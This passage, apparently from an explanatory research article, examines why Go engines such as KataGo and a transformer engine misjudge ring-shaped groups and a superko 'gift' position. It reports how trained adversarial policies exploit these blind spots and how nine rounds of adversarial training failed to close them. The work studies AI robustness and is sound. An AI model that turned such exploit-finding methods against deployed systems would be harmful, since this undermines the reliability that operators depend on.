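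Wu also suspects that the network miscounts eyes in the same way, and this explanation fits the near-certain predictions better. A group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the training data. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it twice, it should predict with near certainty that the ring is alive. A high liberty count is weaker evidence of safety, because a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die if everything around it is alive.

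Other rules could lead a network to underrate a ring-shaped group rather than overrate it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu describes a common rule of thumb for *false eyes*, which look like eyes but do not protect a group. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself lives even though both of its eyes count as false under this rule. A network that followed the rule would therefore underrate the group.

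About two months after KataGo began training on cyclic positions, Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was qualitatively right. Even if the details were wrong, he expected the main cause to be the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. In the later interview, he attributed the problem partly to training data and partly to familiar rules failing on loops.

Nobody has yet found the counting rule inside a network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* raises the question of how Leela Zero counts liberties but traces a different skill, reading *ladders*, sequences in which a fleeing group runs diagonally across the board. It identifies a single channel, very early in the network, that is overwhelmingly important for detecting stones that would interrupt a ladder. A similar analysis could test Wu's hypothesis directly by checking whether some channel's value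 keeps rising from layer to layer around a ring but levels off when the ring is broken.

### Adding rings to the training games

In December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players then found other cyclic positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as KataGo's developer added them. In a recent week, KataGo's contributors generated about 408,000 training games, of which 0.08% would be about 330 and 0.3% about 1,200.

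Within two months of this small change, Wu saw large shifts in the network's predictions for many cyclic positions, and the predictions were still improving. Tseng and colleagues describe a slower effect on actual games. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, and the adversary eventually stopped winning.

The result is strong evidence that the scarcity of training data mattered, because the engine kept the same basic type of network and training method. It also shows that a convolutional network can learn to judge many rings correctly.

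But the repair did not extend to all rings. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the later networks, mostly by continuing the training of earlier ones, and also tested two defences of their own. Each adversary in this table searched 600 positions per move, and the columns give its win rate at different amounts of search by the victim:

| Victim | Adversary's method | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
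|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed interior | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring with a small interior group | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Long ring, many stones one move from capture | 81% | 4% | – |
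| Transformer engine | Ring on a crowded board | – | – | 78% |

The May 2023 result is from Wang and colleagues. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the first sample game of the fixed-interior attack, in which the adversary sets up a sizable group in the centre and the victim builds its ring around it.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data. By May, the fixed-interior attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits. The ring attack's win rate fell much faster than it had after the first additions in 2022.

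The network may by then have learned something general about rings, which made the next kind easier to learn. Or a few positions may have been enough to cover the adversary, because it nearly always built the same interior. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had left fewer ways to attack, which pushed the adversary into a narrow one.

The large-ring attack shows how much was still missing from KataGo's training data. Its additional training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the May 2024 network. Including the earlier adversaries it built on, the attack took 9% as much compute as the network it targeted. The original adversary had taken about 10% as much compute as the undefended network, so the relative compute needed to beat KataGo had not increased, although the new adversary won less often.

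### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. While the victim was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. That share is more than 200 times the share of KataGo's training games that initially started from cyclic positions.

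This design also removes a weakness of self-play, in which both copies can miss the same capture. The adversary could capture the ring, so these games included the consequences of failing to defend it. Misleading results are therefore unlikely to explain the failures that remained.

The victim quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. The final adversary still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim, counting earlier rounds for both.

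All nine adversaries exploited rings, but the rings differed in size, position, surrounding stones and especially the shape of the group inside. A human would hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against any of the rings by capturing the inner group first, which is easy because it has few liberties. The victim, however, had to learn each variation largely anew.

Forgetting does not explain this. If the network could store only one defence at a time, earlier adversaries would have started winning again after it learned a new one. But each victim usually beat every previous adversary when it had at least 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that the victim's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds.

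They also trained a new adversary that had not been part of the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. The new adversary still learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. An adversary trained from the same early version against KataGo's December 2023 network learned the gift attack instead. There was only one run against each victim, but this suggests that rings were still among the easiest weaknesses to find in a network that had trained against them for nine rounds.

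The defence did help somewhat. The new adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits and stopped improving, whereas the original adversary had learned fairly quickly to beat the undefended network at that level. But the defence also made the network a weaker player. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

### Whether the added data were still too sparse

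Wu attributes the renewed attacks to the huge variety of "cyclic positions", of which the added data cover only a small part. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture the inner group, an outside group or both, and each of these groups has its own number of liberties. There may also be a repeated capture to fight over, or a second ring inside the first. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them.

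The number of combinations grows quickly. By a rough count, three sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, three conditions for the inner group, whether an outside group is involved and whether a repeated capture is possible give 108 combinations. If the ring and the inner group can each have from one to eight liberties, there are 6,912. At 1,200 seeded games a week, each combination would occur in about nine games a year, which provide little information because the result of a single game is a noisy label.

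This makes the reply plausible. It also explains why the engine learns to counter each attack it has seen but loses to the next one, and why 18% of the games was not enough. Once an adversary had found one kind of ring that worked, its training did little to push it toward a second kind, so thousands of its games may have covered only a small part of the family. Finding new attacks also took a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the victims.

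But much of the explanation in the reply depends on how the network generalises. The 6,912 combinations matter only if learning about one of them teaches the network little about the others. Humans rarely see large rings either, and Wu says in the interview that they can usually understand the idea after a few examples, although shapes such as the two-headed dragon can confuse them at first. The same shortage of examples therefore does not cause the same failure in a learner that generalises differently.

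The reply is also hard to refute, because after any successful attack one can say that the training data lacked that particular kind of ring. Researchers could test it by dividing cyclic positions into kinds, training a network on some of them, and measuring the value error on the rest. If sparse data are the main problem, the error on the excluded kinds should fall steadily as the number of kinds in training grows, even if the total number of games stays the same. If training instead leaves the network's old rule in place and only adds exceptions, the error on the excluded kinds should hardly change.

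The experiments so far suggest that the defence learned in training carries over partly to new attacks. More search protects the final victim of the nine rounds against the new adversary much better than it protected the original network. However, the large oblong ring beat the May 2024 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for about 17 months.

### Replacing the convolutional network

In each layer of a transformer, every point can draw directly on every other point, so information does not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The network calculates from the current position how much weight to give each point. If a fault specific to convolutions caused the misjudgments, a transformer should avoid them.

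There were reasons to doubt this explanation even before the test. According to the interview, one of the first things Wu added to KataGo was a way to gather information from the whole board within a single layer, which AlphaZero's network lacked. KataGo still misjudged rings. The network can use this information to judge who is ahead or whether there is a repeated capture elsewhere, but a summary of the whole board does not show which stones connect to form a loop.

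Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 by 11.

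So convolutions are not necessary for the error. This removes one part of Wu's original explanation, although he said when he proposed it that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer could still use the counting rule, because it can also learn to add up local contributions, and training would do just as little to correct a rule that nearly always works.

The engine had trained for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training, and training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the engine. The test therefore shows that the transformer has the weakness, but gives little indication of how much compute it would take to exploit a stronger transformer. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

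The type of network may still affect how often the error occurs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduces ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It raised the win rate against four KataGo models on the full-sized board from 53.6% to 60.9%. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet also handles a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but remains vulnerable to some of them.

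Network depth probably matters too. According to KataGo's page of extra networks, a six-block network has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races.

Convolutions are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining candidate. In self-play, an engine's opponent always has the same strength and habits as the engine itself. The engine therefore gains little from exploring unusual plans, and may settle on a way of judging groups that its games never test. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting an engine keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses. Neither has yet been shown to stop the ring attacks.

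### How far search compensates

More search also helps against the newer attacks, but how much depends on the attack. When the victims searched 65,536 positions instead of 4,096, the fixed-interior attack's success rate fell from 65% to 27%. The large-ring attack's rate fell only from 75% to 56%, although its adversary had never trained against victims that searched more than 1,024 positions.

Extra search makes an engine stronger against any opponent, so a fall in an adversary's win rate does not by itself show that search fixes a particular blind spot. Tseng and colleagues therefore also matched each network against itself, holding one copy's search fixed and increasing the other's. The victims needed more extra search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat their own copies. Search was more effective against the gift attack and against the adversary that leaves many of its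 stones one move from capture.

Shallow search and inaccurate evaluation are hard to treat as competing causes here. A search that reached the capture would find the correct result whatever the value head predicted, and an accurate value head would make it unnecessary to search that far. Shallow search explains why the program plays the mistake, but not why the network's estimate is wrong.

### The gift attack

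The gift attack is the hardest case for an explanation based on missing data, because the engine has seen similar shapes many times.

The attack uses *superko*, the rule against recreating an earlier position. The victim already has one stone in a vulnerable spot and adds a second next to it. The adversary captures both with a single stone. Normally, the victim would capture that stone in return, but the rule forbids this because the board would then look exactly as it did before the victim added the second stone. The adversary has arranged the position so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life.

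The victim had trained under superko rules, and its input marks moves that these rules forbid. But when it decides whether to offer the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input does not mark it yet. Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange because it would not benefit the victim even without the superko rule.

Wu found that changing the superko setting did not change the network's predictions for these positions. He believes the rule affects the value of far fewer than one position in a thousand. Shapes like the gift also occur fairly often in ordinary games, usually with a different order of moves that makes the rule irrelevant and the gift harmless. His best guess is that the network has learned from these cases that the shape is safe.

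Suppose the shape occurs in 10,000 training positions, and the player offering the gift wins 9,990 of them but loses the other ten because of the rule. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the best prediction for a network that doesn't account for the rule is the average, (9,990 − 10)/10,000 = 0.998. That prediction is off by 0.002 for each win and by 1.998, nearly the largest possible error, for each of the ten losses.

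This is another case of training mismatch. Whether a position counts as missing from the data depends on how finely one describes it. The shape is common, but it rarely occurs together with a particular order of moves and a relevant superko rule. Counting only how often the shape appears would therefore overstate how well the data cover such positions.

The evidence for the other predictions is mixed. Older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift attack, even though the adversary rarely beats them, which suggests a shared rule. Adding examples quickly stopped this attack, as expected if missing data caused the errors. Because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep, search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings. Yet the adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Wu notes that the policy head and the value head both miss the problem, so they do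 little to steer the search toward those two or three moves.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. Adding examples by hand mostly works, though KataGo still misjudges some configurations, and nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all cyclic positions.

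These corrections depend on continued training with the right positions. In April 2025, KataGo's site published a network that a group of competitive users had privately trained further. According to the site, it is about as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger in normal games, but may lack some of the later fixes for blind spots. A network can therefore match a closely related one in normal games without sharing its corrections for rare errors.

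KataGo has since switched to transformer networks. Its training site announced the first official release with transformer support on July 29, 2026, and describes the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run in late August. The run has accumulated more than 106 million training games, and its strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. The developers believe that training problems are still limiting the transformers.

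The announcements compare playing strength and give no results for cyclic positions. The announced transformers would allow a much better test than the one Tseng and colleagues trained, because they are far stronger and belong to a project that has added cyclic positions to its training games for years. Testing them on positions from the old attacks would show only whether the known fixes still work after the switch to transformers. Finding out whether transformers generalise better from the same examples would require training a new adversary against them.

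### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Missing data explain why the errors survived so long and why small additions to the training games succeeded, but not why the wrong estimates were so close to certainty, why separately trained engines made similar mistakes, or why the victim failed to carry its defence from one ring to the next. A wrongly learned rule explains all three. The edited positions are direct evidence for such a rule, but the specific counting rule is still a conjecture, and the gift attack would require a different one.

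The weakest of the four explanations is that convolutional networks are at fault. A convolutional network learned to judge most known rings, and a transformer failed on them. Shallow search explains only some of the misjudgments, and it explains more for the gift attack than for rings.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the networks learned a rule that works on ordinary positions and saw too few exceptions to correct it. How far missing data explain the misjudgments depends on how many different kinds of ring a network must see before it judges an unfamiliar one correctly, which nobody has measured. If a few hundred well-chosen kinds were enough, missing data would be the main problem, and fixing it would be feasible. If the number keeps growing with every new attack, the main problem is how these networks generalise.
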